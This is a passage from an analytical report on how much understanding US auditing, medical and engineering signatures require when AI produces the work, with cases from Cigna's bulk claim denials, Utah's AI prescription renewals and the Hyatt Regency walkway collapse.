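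### What regulators have said about AI

The firms that PCAOB staff asked about generative AI in 2024 were using it mainly for administration and research, such as drafting memos and summarising accounting policies. Most thought the existing standards did not prevent them from using it, although CalCPA notes that the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this.

By November 2025, firms were using AI to examine every journal entry in a company's books, according to a board member's remarks in the PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025). The board member worried that unclear rules would drive firms back to less effective manual methods. At the same meeting, Botic, then the acting chair, warned that AI might erode auditors' scepticism, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB SEIAG Meeting Highlights* (2025). These concerns are compatible, because a team that tests a few dozen entries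 by hand may miss more than a team whose AI agent tests them all, but may also be less likely to overestimate what it has done.

In the April 2026 speech, the PCAOB's Botic asked how people who had never performed basic audit procedures would learn to review an AI system that performed them. Junior auditors used to learn why a procedure mattered by carrying it out under supervision. Botic also quoted guidance on generative and agentic AI from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council. The council thinks these tools could significantly improve audits but warns that their outputs may be deficient, that auditors may misuse them and that the resulting methods may not comply with auditing standards. A partner can misuse even accurate output, for example by reading "no exceptions found" as "no errors".

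Demetrios Logothetis, who became chair of the PCAOB in 2026, expects AI to make accounting stronger but thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job, according to *PCAOB's Logothetis* (Hood, 2026). The board has not yet adopted a standard specifically on AI. In its *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026), published in July, it promised only to assess whether auditors need more guidance. By November, its staff were planning guidance on the use of "super intelligence" by companies and auditors, according to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*. The term is the board's own, and it is not clear how it differs from AI.

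For now, the general standards apply. AS 1000 and the amendments on technology-assisted analysis both cover audits of calendar-year 2026 accounts. All firms now have 14 days, instead of 45, to complete the file after releasing a report. The board's new quality control standard, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026, along with an amended AS 1215 that keeps the experienced-auditor test.

PCAOB Chairman Logothetis said in June 2026 that inspectors would now focus mainly on each firm's quality control system and use reviews of individual audits to corroborate their findings (*PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*). This makes sense for AI, because a firm may use one tool on hundreds of audits and repeat the same mistake in each. But as a result, inspectors will probably learn less about what individual partners understood.

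### What the partner can say about the unflagged entries

Auditors test journal entries partly because managers can use them to falsify the accounts. Suppose a manufacturer made 200,000 journal entries last year, and an AI agent examines them all and flags 40. The audit team investigates those 40 and finds four improper entries, which the company corrects. Before signing, the partner must also consider the 199,960 entries that the agent didn't flag.

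The audit partner cannot say that the entries the agent left unflagged are correct, only that they did not look suspicious enough by its criteria. She also cannot draw conclusions about them from the 40 flagged entries that the team investigated, because auditors may not project results from items chosen for particular characteristics onto the rest. She cannot tell from the 40 flags how many improper entries the agent missed, because that depends on the share it catches. If it catches 80 per cent, finding four improper entries among the 40 suggests that there were about five in total and that it missed one. If it catches only 20 per cent, there were probably about 20 and it missed 16.

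The audit partner needs to be able to explain why the team has reasonable grounds to believe that the unflagged entries contain no material misstatement. The agent must have received all the entries, which the team can check by reconciling their totals with the accounts. She also needs to know what kinds of improper entry the agent tends to miss. Suppose the finance manager records $300,000 of routine maintenance as new equipment every month, which could raise the year's profit by up to $3.6 million. WorldCom did something similar with its line costs. An agent that looks for unusual entries may pass all 12 of the manager's entries, because the same person posts the same amount on the same day each month.

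A comparison with the previous year might expose the problem, because recorded maintenance costs would have fallen by $3.6 million even though the factory ran the same machines for the same hours. The partner doesn't have to find the 12 entries herself, but she should know that the agent is weak at spotting regular entries like these and be able to say which other test covers them.

She should also ask why the agent flagged 40 entries rather than 400. Somebody chose the threshold, perhaps because the team had time to investigate about 40. If the agent ranks entries by how suspicious they look, the team could examine the next 40. Finding three more improper entries would suggest the threshold was too strict. (A later section covers how many unflagged entries to sample.) If an earlier run flagged 55 entries and the team changed the settings to get 40, the file should probably explain why the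 other 15 no longer mattered. The PCAOB requires the file to include any information the auditor identified that contradicts the final conclusions on significant issues.

Documenting the agent's test is harder than documenting an ordinary one. The PCAOB's examples of adequate descriptions include all cheques over $10,000 from October's payments journal, and every 40th invoice starting with number 452. An outsider could repeat either selection, but could repeat a selection of "entries the agent considered unusual" only if the file also recorded the agent's version, instructions, data and threshold. Even that may not be enough, because some agents give different answers each time. CalCPA reports that inspectors have found firms using AI to detect anomalies without documenting how they calibrated it, what data it used or how they evaluated false alarms, though it doesn't cite any particular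 inspection. It adds that under the separate standards for private companies, a note that the team used an AI tool does not meet the documentation rule.

The partner can leave most of this work to someone on the team who knows the agent well. But relying on an agent to look for fraud is surely a significant judgement, so she has to determine for herself that the reliance was appropriate. If nobody can tell her roughly how often the agent misses improper entries, or which kinds it misses, she should give little weight to the absence of a flag and ask for other tests before she signs.

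## What clinicians must review before they sign

Doctors sign documents all day, while an audit partner may sign a handful of opinions a year, each after months of work. What a doctor asserts by signing depends on the document. A doctor who signs a clinical note asserts that it accurately records what the patient said and what the doctor found and decided. A radiologist who signs an imaging report claims to have interpreted the images. A doctor who signs a prescription asserts that this drug, at this dose, suits this patient now. An insurer's doctor who signs a denial asserts that a treatment was not medically necessary.

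A doctor who saw the patient can check most of a note by reading it. If an AI scribe writes that the patient has no chest pain, but the patient mentioned having it when climbing stairs, the doctor can catch the error by remembering the visit. Prescriptions are harder to check. Metformin, a common diabetes drug, can be dangerous for people with severe kidney disease. A renewal request might list the right patient, the right drug and the usual dose, and still be wrong because the patient's kidneys have got worse since the last prescription. To catch the error, the doctor has to know that the decision depends on kidney function and ask for a recent blood test.

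The rules below mostly require clinicians to look, not to understand. Medicare's rule for supervising trainees requires the supervising physician to be present, and a Texas law on AI-created records requires clinicians to review them. California's law on insurance denials comes closest to requiring understanding, because whoever denies care must be competent to evaluate the clinical issues. Federal guidance on medical software recommends that manufacturers make understanding possible, but doesn't require doctors to try to understand.

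### Signing for a resident's work

Doctors in US teaching hospitals signed for other people's work long before AI. Residents, doctors still in specialist training, provide much of the care, and a senior "teaching physician" bills for it. Under *Physician fee schedule payment for services of teaching physicians*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays teaching physicians only if they were present during the key portion of the service. In surgery, the teaching physician must be present for all critical portions and immediately available for the rest, but may leave the resident to make and close the incision.

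Presence generally means being in the same room as the patient, according to *Teaching Physicians*, guidance from Palmetto GBA, a company that processes Medicare claims. The version of the rule on FindLaw also allowed a live video link during the COVID-19 emergency.

A teaching physician's signature under a resident's note is weak evidence that the physician was present, so Medicare has asked for more. Under rules revised in 2002, according to a University of Florida summary for its doctors, teaching physicians had to document their own participation but did not have to repeat what the resident had written. Since 2019, Medicare's manual has required the records of visits with residents to show that the physician was present and took part. CodingIntel's *CMS policy update* points out that the revised section dropped the sample statements that had been in the manual for years. For procedures,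 the Code of Federal Regulations (2005) already let a nurse's note show that the physician was there, which seems better evidence than a stock sentence from the physician claiming the fee.

A physician could satisfy this payment rule while understanding little, but one who watched the key portion of an operation has seen what happened and could have asked the resident about it at the time. The same idea is hard to apply to AI, because a model can summarise 300 pages of records in seconds and there is no key portion to attend. The closest equivalent is having been present for the events the AI describes. A doctor can check an AI-written note of a visit she conducted against her own memory, but she would have to go back to the records to check an AI summary of ten years of other doctors' notes.

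### The Texas duty to review AI-created records

The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Artificial Intelligence in Electronic Health Record* lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment if they act within the scope of their licence and review all the records created with it. Their review must be consistent with medical records standards, and they must tell patients about the AI, as Pierce explains in *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access*. These duties took effect on 1 September 2025. Penalties under the act range from $5,000 to $250,000 per violation, depending on intent, according to Goodwin's *New Texas Law Regulates Use of EHRs and AI Tools* (2025).

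Clinicians seem to have a duty to read what they sign. Standards for medical records generally concern whether a record is complete and accurate. A doctor who checks an AI-drafted assessment against the visit and corrects the mistakes has probably complied, even if she couldn't explain the draft's choice of blood-pressure drug. But malpractice law still applies to that choice, so she would be wise to understand the reasons for it too.

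The duty may also not cover AI scribes, a common use of AI. It applies to practitioners who use AI "for diagnostic purposes", and a doctor whose scribe only writes up visits could argue that this use isn't diagnostic.

### The FDA's independent-review test

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Congress exempted decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

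The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance whose current version dates from 29 January, describes what that last criterion involves. The maker should explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it was built on and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should show the relevant facts about each patient and anything missing. If it recommends an antibiotic and shows that it had no allergy record for the patient, the doctor knows to ask about allergies and which answer would change the recommendation. This is close to the opening section's definition of understanding.

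But this is a test for the product. A doctor who accepts the antibiotic without opening the explanation has not violated anything in the guidance. Nor does the FDA ban software whose reasoning a doctor can't review. Such software is a device, and the FDA can demand evidence that it is safe and effective. The FDA therefore accepts either a doctor who is able to follow the reasoning or regulatory oversight of whether the product works. This seems a sensible division, though the first option protects patients only if doctors use the explanation. (A later section covers experiments on how well clinicians check AI output.)

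The FDA warns that automation bias can lead doctors to follow bad advice, or to miss something because the software did not prompt them. It also says software for urgent decisions fails the independent-review test, because the doctor is unlikely to have time for that review. A tool that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack may be exempt from device regulation, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is not.

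The January 2026 guidance made two main changes to the 2022 version. The law firm Hooper Lundy says exempt software previously had to offer a list of options. The FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency also moved its limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says this move leaves the agency's overall approach the same.

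The first change makes it easier to approve without thinking. A doctor who sees three treatments has at least some reason to compare them, though she could still pick the top one without doing so. If she sees only one, she has to know the alternatives already to judge whether they are worse.

The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that uses a radiologist's own findings to draft a summary, including a diagnosis, for a professional to revise and finalise. If the software also analyses the image to produce the findings, it is a device. A radiologist who supplied the findings has already interpreted the scan and can check the draft against what she saw. If the software produced them, she could sign a fluent report without looking at the scan, and would then be claiming an interpretation she never made.

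### Denials that doctors signed in bulk

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had signed such refusals without opening the patient's file. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. A system called PXDX checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses for the test or procedure. If it was not, the claim went to a company doctor, who rejected it in a batch with others.

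Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at that average speed. At five minutes a claim, it would have taken her about five years of full-time work.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, that the reviews happened after treatment and so did not deny anyone care, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. Former Cigna doctors confirmed they used the system to reject claims quickly. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created it, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and defended the system as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. Cigna itself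 estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal.

Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that found he lacked vitamin D. Cigna's system hadn't required anyone to look at the case before the first refusal. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor apparently did look at it, but upheld the refusal because the records showed no previously documented deficiency. That reason doesn't make sense, because doctors use a blood test to document a deficiency. An outside reviewer eventually found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

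Two Cigna members sued in federal court in California, claiming that the company broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, according to The Hospitalist. Cigna responded that it uses the technology to verify coding.

California has since passed a law covering this kind of system. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), which took effect in January 2025, only a licensed physician or other health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. According to DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024), the law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, and reviews after treatment as well as before. An insurer therefore couldn't avoid the law by arguing that PXDX was only a matching list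 or that the patient had already had the test.

The law also requires the tools to use the patient's own clinical information, as Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* explains. Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised* interprets the law as requiring the professional to have reviewed the patient's history and records. Under that interpretation, signing 50 unopened files would be illegal.

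It is less clear how the law would treat a competent doctor who opened each file for ten seconds, since she would be competent whether or not she used her skill on this patient. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1411* (2025), as introduced, would require a specialist to open the patient's records and document the review before a denial. That is easier to enforce, because software can record when someone opened a file, but the specialist would only have to look at the records.

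### Prescriptions without a doctor's signature

Utah now lets an AI service renew some prescriptions without a doctor's signature. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah can waive its own rules for companies testing new technology. Since January 2026, it has let the service, Doctronic, renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs at $4 per renewal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an essay by the physician Azra Bihorac. The system questions the patient, confirms the existing prescription in a pharmacy database, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. It can't prescribe a new drug or renew a controlled one.

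Doctors are due to withdraw in stages. Within each group of drugs, they review the first 250 requests before anything goes to the pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that the system works alone, with about 10 per cent of prescriptions randomly checked for safety, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July, though the company expected those reviews to end soon. In March, eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for the programme to be halted.

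A newer Utah pilot covers first prescriptions. Nolla Health's app, which began operating in September, prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily, and after that a doctor reviews a weekly sample, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The app works partly from photographs of the patient's face. Under the FDA's guidance, software that analyses medical images or makes recommendations directly to patients is a device, so Utah's waiver may not settle whether the app is legal. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in at least one other case, Doctronic's, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

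Utah's best argument, made in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), is that clinicians frequently sign off on renewals from a queue, with limited individual review of recent tests or changes in the patient's health. The memorandum acknowledges that national data on this are sparse. Pharmacists in most states can already issue an emergency refill from dispensing records alone. A system that asks every patient about side effects could well be safer than a tired doctor clicking through 40 requests.

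The office concedes that up-to-date records matter most in treating long-term illness, which is what Doctronic does. It recommended that Doctronic encourage but not require patients to share their records, partly because the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memo, which proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for chlorthalidone, a drug on the list. As four researchers wrote in a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article that Bihorac quotes, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Without information that a patient's kidneys are failing, Doctronic has no basis for calling a doctor.

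Doctronic says its system agrees with human doctors 97 per cent of the time and has caused no adverse events. The agreement rate is less reassuring than it sounds, because if doctors would approve 97 of every 100 requests, a system that approved everything would achieve the same rate. Utah's *Regulatory Relief Process* sensibly expects companies to compare AI-doctor disagreement with how often doctors disagree with each other, and to describe the disputed cases. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. Among the renewals that doctors reviewed, there were 13 safety flags in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI.

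Utah relies on a restricted list of drugs, rules for when to call a doctor, and checks on a sample of prescriptions instead of a signature on each one. These could work well for measuring the system's overall safety, but they protect individual patients less. Suppose the system renews 10,000 prescriptions by itself and 100 are unsafe. A 10 per cent sample would contain about ten of those, which should be enough to alert the company. The other 90 or so patients would take the drug without a doctor considering whether they should, and the ten in the sample might already have started taking it.

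Responsibility also becomes harder to trace. When a doctor wrongly renews a drug, the patient can complain about a named person with a licence and an insurer. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and its agreement with Utah preserves patients' legal remedies. But the terms of service that the state's AI office reviewed in May disclaimed the company's liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would usually be $200. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. In late August, the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article still described terms that capped damages and sent disputes to individual arbitration.

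## What an engineer must be able to answer before sealing a design

Rules on clinical signatures mostly require that the doctor looked at the record. Engineering rules in some US states also require that the engineer can answer questions about the design. Each state licenses its own professional engineers, who seal drawings and reports with a personal stamp and signature. An engineer who seals a document claims to have been in "responsible charge" of the work and that the work is competent and meets the profession's standards, according to *What a PE Says with their Signature and Stamp* (2023), a guide from the National Society of Professional Engineers.

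Neither claim is a promise that the design has no mistakes. Under FBPE's *61G15, F.A.C* (2019), the Florida engineering board's edition of its rules, an engineer's certification is based on "knowledge, information and belief" and is not a guarantee.

### Responsible charge

A licensed engineer must have responsible charge of engineering work before sealing it. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the state licensing boards, publishes a model law for states to copy, which defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision of engineering work".

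The Florida Administrative Code's *61G15-18.011 Definitions* explains what that control involves. The engineer must personally make any decision that could affect public safety, or review and approve it before anyone implements it, and in either case must consider the alternatives. These decisions include which designs to compare, which materials and standards to use, and how to test the finished structure. The engineer must also judge other people's recommendations before they go into the work, and know the technical abilities of the people doing it.

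An engineer can therefore delegate most of the drawing and arithmetic, but not the decisions that could hurt someone. Florida had human staff in mind when it wrote the duty to know people's abilities. For an AI tool, as for the audit partner's agent, the nearest equivalent is probably knowing its record on similar work.

### Florida's question test

Florida also has a test for whether an engineer was in responsible charge. The engineer must be able to answer questions about project decisions in "sufficient detail as to leave little doubt" about the engineer's proficiency and personal involvement. The questions might cover the design criteria, the building codes, the methods of analysis, the choice of materials or the cost of other solutions. Engineers only have to show that they made the decisions and knew enough to make them, and don't have to defend them as if under cross-examination.

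AI makes it easier for an engineer to have proficiency without involvement, or the reverse. An engineer who spends two weeks studying a finished AI design may be able to explain all of it, but she didn't decide which alternatives to consider. Another might choose between the AI system's options at every stage without being able to explain why the chosen design is sound. Florida's test should reveal both problems, but only if someone asks the engineers about their work.

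Usually nobody does. Raybon (2025), in *Regulation in the AI Era*, asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced. Raybon is the Florida board's executive director, and the same newsletter gives the board's enforcement figures. In the year to June 2025, the board renewed 41,603 licences and processed 192 complaints about engineering practice of all kinds. It issued 17 final orders, suspended two licences and revoked none. An engineer who can't explain a sealed design will probably never have to, unless it fails or someone complains. (A later section covers oral examination as a general method.)

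### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, shows how much a single question can reveal. Two walkways hung from steel rods above the lobby, one at the fourth floor and the other directly below it at the second. On 17 July 1981, both fell onto a crowded dance, killing 114 people and injuring about 200.

In the original design, each rod ran in one piece from the ceiling, through a beam under the fourth-floor walkway, to a beam under the second-floor walkway. A nut on the rod held up each beam. The design load from each walkway at each connection was about 90 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of nine tonnes. The top of the rod therefore carried 180 kilonewtons, but the upper nut carried only 90, because the load from the lower walkway went up the rod without passing through the upper beam.

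A one-piece rod would have needed a thread along much of its length so that someone could wind the upper nut into place. The steel fabricator proposed using two shorter rods instead. One ran from the ceiling to the fourth-floor beam, and the other ran from the fourth-floor beam down to the second-floor beam. The lower walkway now hung from the upper one, so the nut under the upper beam had to hold both:

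| | One rod | Two rods |
|---|---|---|
| Load at the top of the upper rod | 180 kN | 180 kN |
| Load on the rod between the walkways | 90 kN | 90 kN |
| Load on the nut under the second-floor beam | 90 kN | 90 kN |
| Load on the nut under the fourth-floor beam | 90 kN | 180 kN |

The change was a bit like two people hanging from the same rope, and the lower one letting go to hold the upper one's ankles instead. The rope carries the same weight as before, but the upper person's hands carry twice as much. An engineer who checked only whether the rods were strong enough would have found nothing wrong.

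Asking "What is hanging from the nut under the fourth-floor beam?" would have exposed the problem. Before the change the answer was one walkway, and afterwards it was two. An engineer can answer this without a computer, or even without knowing the size of the load. A natural follow-up would have been to ask for the calculation showing that the connection could hold both walkways, but nobody had done that calculation. Federal investigators later found that even the original connection would have had only about 60 per cent of the strength the building code required, and that doubling the load reduced this to about 30 per cent.

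According to the Missouri appeals court that later upheld the loss of two engineers' licences, a technician checking the fabricator's drawings asked about the change to the project engineer, who replied that two rods were basically the same as one. The reply included no load or reason, and the technician, though right to ask, had no way to tell a considered answer from a guess. This is why Florida's demand for "sufficient detail" matters.

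The engineers argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections. The court held that the engineer who sealed the plans could not delegate responsibility for them. The engineers' argument would be a poor one for AI-written details too. An AI system that adapts a design to make it easier to build might propose hundreds of small substitutions and label each one "equivalent". For each structural substitution, the engineer needs to know whether the load still takes the same path to the ground.

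### Whether review after the fact is enough

Under NSPE's position statement on responsible charge, an engineer must take part in the design from conception to completion. Reviewing documents "after preparation without involvement in the design and development process" does not count as responsible charge.

The society's ethics board applied this position to AI in Case 24-02, which NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025) describes. An environmental engineer had two jobs at the same site: writing a report on a groundwater contaminant and designing changes to the groundwater infrastructure. The mentor who used to check the engineer's drafts had retired. The engineer used AI for both jobs, although the drafting tool was new to the market and the engineer had never tried it.

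The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases. The client found it satisfactory apart from minor edits, though it read as if two people had written it. The engineer gave the drawings only a cursory review and adjusted a few elements to suit the site. The client found that the drawings had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

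The board decided that the report had remained under the engineer's direction and control, much as if a junior had drafted it. It still criticised the engineer for putting the client's private information into an open AI tool without permission and for leaving out technical citations. It found that sealing the drawings was unethical because the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge over them, though it saw nothing inherently wrong with using AI to draft them.

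This reasoning fits the society's position less well than it first appears. The engineer handled both documents similarly, supplying the client's information, letting the software produce a draft and then changing it. The main difference was how carefully the engineer checked the result. The case shows that a cursory review is not enough, but it doesn't show whether a thorough review of finished AI drawings would have been enough.

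An engineer who takes over another's project can't take part in decisions already made, so NSPE's own guide accepts a very thorough review instead. The new engineer must review all the calculations, assemble a complete file and be able to endorse the design.

Utah more widely allows engineers to seal plans they didn't prepare. Under the state's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, an engineer may seal plans prepared in any state by another licensed engineer or an architect, or plans by people who are exempt from licensing. The engineer must first give the plans "a thorough review" for compliance with the law and professional standards, and must make any necessary corrections before submitting them. Land surveyors may seal only work that they prepared or supervised.

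Utah's more permissive option probably doesn't cover a design that an AI system produced by itself, because the system has no licence and is hard to describe as a person exempt from needing one. The engineer would have to argue that she had personally prepared the plans using AI as a tool, which is much easier if she made the main decisions. Otherwise, the option is probably limited to work by people, most of whom could be asked to explain their decisions.

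One can reasonably argue for allowing review after the fact, since someone who didn't make the design has no stake in it and may notice what its designers have stopped seeing. The Hyatt walkways collapsed even though their engineers had worked on the project from early on. But a finished set of drawings rarely shows which alternatives the designer rejected or what the designer assumed about the ground. Changes are also expensive by then, so a reviewer who finds a serious problem a week before construction will be under pressure to decide that it's minor.

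With AI, there is less reason to choose between early involvement and independent review. A system that can draft a design overnight can also stop after an hour and show the engineer three rough options. The ethics board in Case 24-02 similarly recommended that the engineer set guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenge what the system proposes, and accept the result only after understanding it. An engineer who does this is involved from the start, and can still ask a colleague who wasn't to review the drawings at the end.

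### Reproducing the work without AI

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors set a higher standard in July 2025. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require an engineer who uses AI to be capable of "reproducing the output independently from any AI program", fully understand the results, control the data that goes in, and keep records of inputs, outputs and checks. The requirement to be able to reproduce the output comes close to the strongest claim in the opening section, that the signer could have produced the work personally.

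The existing state rule that the guidelines interpret is closer to Florida's and requires engineers to be able to answer questions about the decisions they made. The board added the part about reproduction specifically for AI.

Engineers have relied for decades on software whose calculations they couldn't replicate by hand. A structural analysis program may divide a building into 50,000 small pieces and solve the equations for all of them together, which nobody could do on paper in a working lifetime. NSPE's ethics board accepted computer-aided design in a 1990 case, provided the engineer was proficient with the system and knew its limitations. The North Carolina guidelines don't forbid this, because they require independence from AI rather than from computers. An engineer who can get the same answer from a conventional program should therefore meet the standard.

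The best reason to trust a conventional program that you can't replicate, but not an AI model, is that the program applies a published method and normally gives the same answer every time, so its developers can test it against problems with known solutions. An AI model may give a different design the next time it is given the same problem. But this distinction is getting harder to apply, because an AI agent can run the conventional program to do its calculations.

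Suppose an agent prepares the input file for a structural program, runs it and reports that a connection carries 90 kilonewtons. The engineer runs the same file without the agent and also gets 90. If the agent modeled two short rods as one long one, her run repeats the mistake. To find it, she would have to build the model herself from the drawings or work out what load hangs from the nut at that connection.

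The word "output" is also ambiguous. If an AI system compares 50,000 layouts for a roof and picks the lightest safe one, a competent engineer may be able to prove that it is safe even though she could not have found it herself. She can seal it in North Carolina if "output" means the calculations showing that the roof will stand, but not if it means the layout. The first reading seems much better, since the people under the roof need it to be safe, whoever thought of the layout. The engineer should still compare the layout with one or two of her own, so that she can say what makes it better.

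Whatever software is used, an engineer can reproduce some of its results by hand. A simple example is a 10-metre beam supported at both ends and carrying 12 kilonewtons per metre. Its largest bending moment, a measure of how strongly the load bends the beam, is the load per metre times the square of the span, divided by eight: 12 × 10² ÷ 8 = 150 kilonewton-metres. If the software reports 15, there is probably a mistake in the units. By the same formula, lengthening the beam to 12 metres would raise the moment to 216, an increase of 44 per cent. An engineer who can do this for the main parts of a structure understands a good deal about it, even if she could never reproduce the full analysis.

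The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) is far less demanding. The board treats AI like any other software tool. Engineers should check that its output is complete, accurate and consistent with accepted engineering principles, and should not use it for projects outside their existing competence. The board decided that its current rules were adequate and did not need a new policy to supplement them.

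North Carolina's standard does more to stop engineers from sealing work they could never have judged. But both boards already tell engineers not to use AI outside their competence, which deals with much of that problem. An ability also helps only if the engineer uses it. The Hyatt engineers could surely have worked out the load on the upper nut in a few minutes, but they didn't.

### What NCEES has decided

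NCEES adopted a position statement on AI at its annual meeting in August 2025, as its *Licensure Exchange* (2025) reported. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) includes the full text. Under the statement, engineers keep ultimate responsibility for decisions and must make "independent checks" of AI output before using it. They should be able to document the methods, data and assumptions behind that output, and they must understand what AI can and cannot do.

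That last duty concerns the tool. The statement has no equivalent of Florida's questions or North Carolina's reproduction standard, so an engineer could know a lot about AI, check the output in several ways and still be unable to explain the design. The statement also isn't law. The Idaho board sent it to its engineers in January 2026 and pointed out that the state had not adopted it. NCEES left the details to the state boards and urged them to write specific guidelines or rules.

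In its *Policy manual* (2025), NCEES is more precise about what a seal means on "record drawings", which show what a contractor is believed to have built. It recognises that engineers sometimes have to seal these drawings without having supervised the work. They should then add a note listing their sources, stating that they believe the drawing is correct and warning that they cannot guarantee its accuracy. NCEES allows this note because it doesn't regard recording what somebody built as engineering work. Designing a structure plainly is engineering work, so the same reason doesn't justify putting the note on an AI-generated design.

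The council seems to have done little more about AI in 2026. NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) lists 96 motions for its August meeting, none of which mentions AI in its title. One committee suggested a course on maintaining responsible charge when using AI, and a database of what each state allows. Another reviewed the model rule on seals and recommended no change for now. Its concern was freelancers selling designs online under seals stolen from real engineers, rather than AI.

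Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, suggests in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) how boards might handle complaints in the meantime. Cornett thinks investigators should ask not only whether the engineer used AI, but also whether it was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly and under suitable oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the result.

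For now, whether checking a finished AI design is enough to justify sealing it may depend on the state. Suppose an AI system designs a footbridge by itself, and an engineer then spends two weeks checking it until she can explain every part. Texas's opinion on AI requires little more than that. In Florida she could show proficiency but might struggle to show involvement, and in North Carolina she would also have to show that she could reproduce the output without AI. She would have a stronger case in all three states if she had set the loads and constraints before the system started, chosen between its early options herself, and recorded her reasons.

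## Choosing how much understanding a signature should require

The professions differ from one another even more than the state engineering boards do. This table simplifies the main US rules:

| | Securities | Audit | Medicine | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the signature asserts | The filing is accurate, as far as the officer knows | The accounts are fair, with reasonable assurance | Depends on the document: a true record, a reading of a scan, a suitable treatment | The engineer controlled the work, and it is competent |
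| What the signer must do personally | Review the report; for an offering, make sure of a reasonable investigation | Review enough of the file to judge the significant decisions | Attend the key part of a resident's work; in Texas, review AI-created records | Make or approve every decision that affects safety |
| What the signer may rely on | Company controls; named experts, unless there is a red flag | Supervised staff, specialists and software | Residents, colleagues' records and software | Staff and software, for most drawing and arithmetic |
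| Who tests understanding | A court, after investors sue | Inspectors, who mainly test the file | Almost nobody | In Florida the board can, usually after a complaint |
| What can follow a false signature | Investor claims; SEC action, mainly where there is fraud | Discipline by the PCAOB; lawsuits | Lost Medicare payments, state fines, malpractice claims | Suspension or loss of the licence |

Hardly anyone tests the signer's understanding before the work goes out. Auditing comes closest because it has a second senior reviewer. In other fields, people usually question the signer only after something has gone wrong.

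### A right answer without understanding, and an error despite it

Two hypothetical signers show what a professional could be punished for under each standard. Ruth reads an AI-written document, completes her firm's checklist and signs. Everything in the document is correct, but she can't explain why its main conclusion holds. Daniel can explain every conclusion in his document and what would change it. He makes the checks a careful colleague would make, but misses one serious error.

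| Standard | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Section 302 certification | Passes | Passes, if he didn't know of the error |
| Section 11 | Not liable | Not liable, if a court agrees that he investigated reasonably |
| Australian duty in *Healey* | Probably in breach | Probably not in breach |
| Audit partner's duties | Falls short, if the conclusion rests on a significant judgement | Passes, if the evidence was sufficient |
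| Texas duty to review AI-created medical records | Probably passes | Probably passes, though a harmed patient could still sue |
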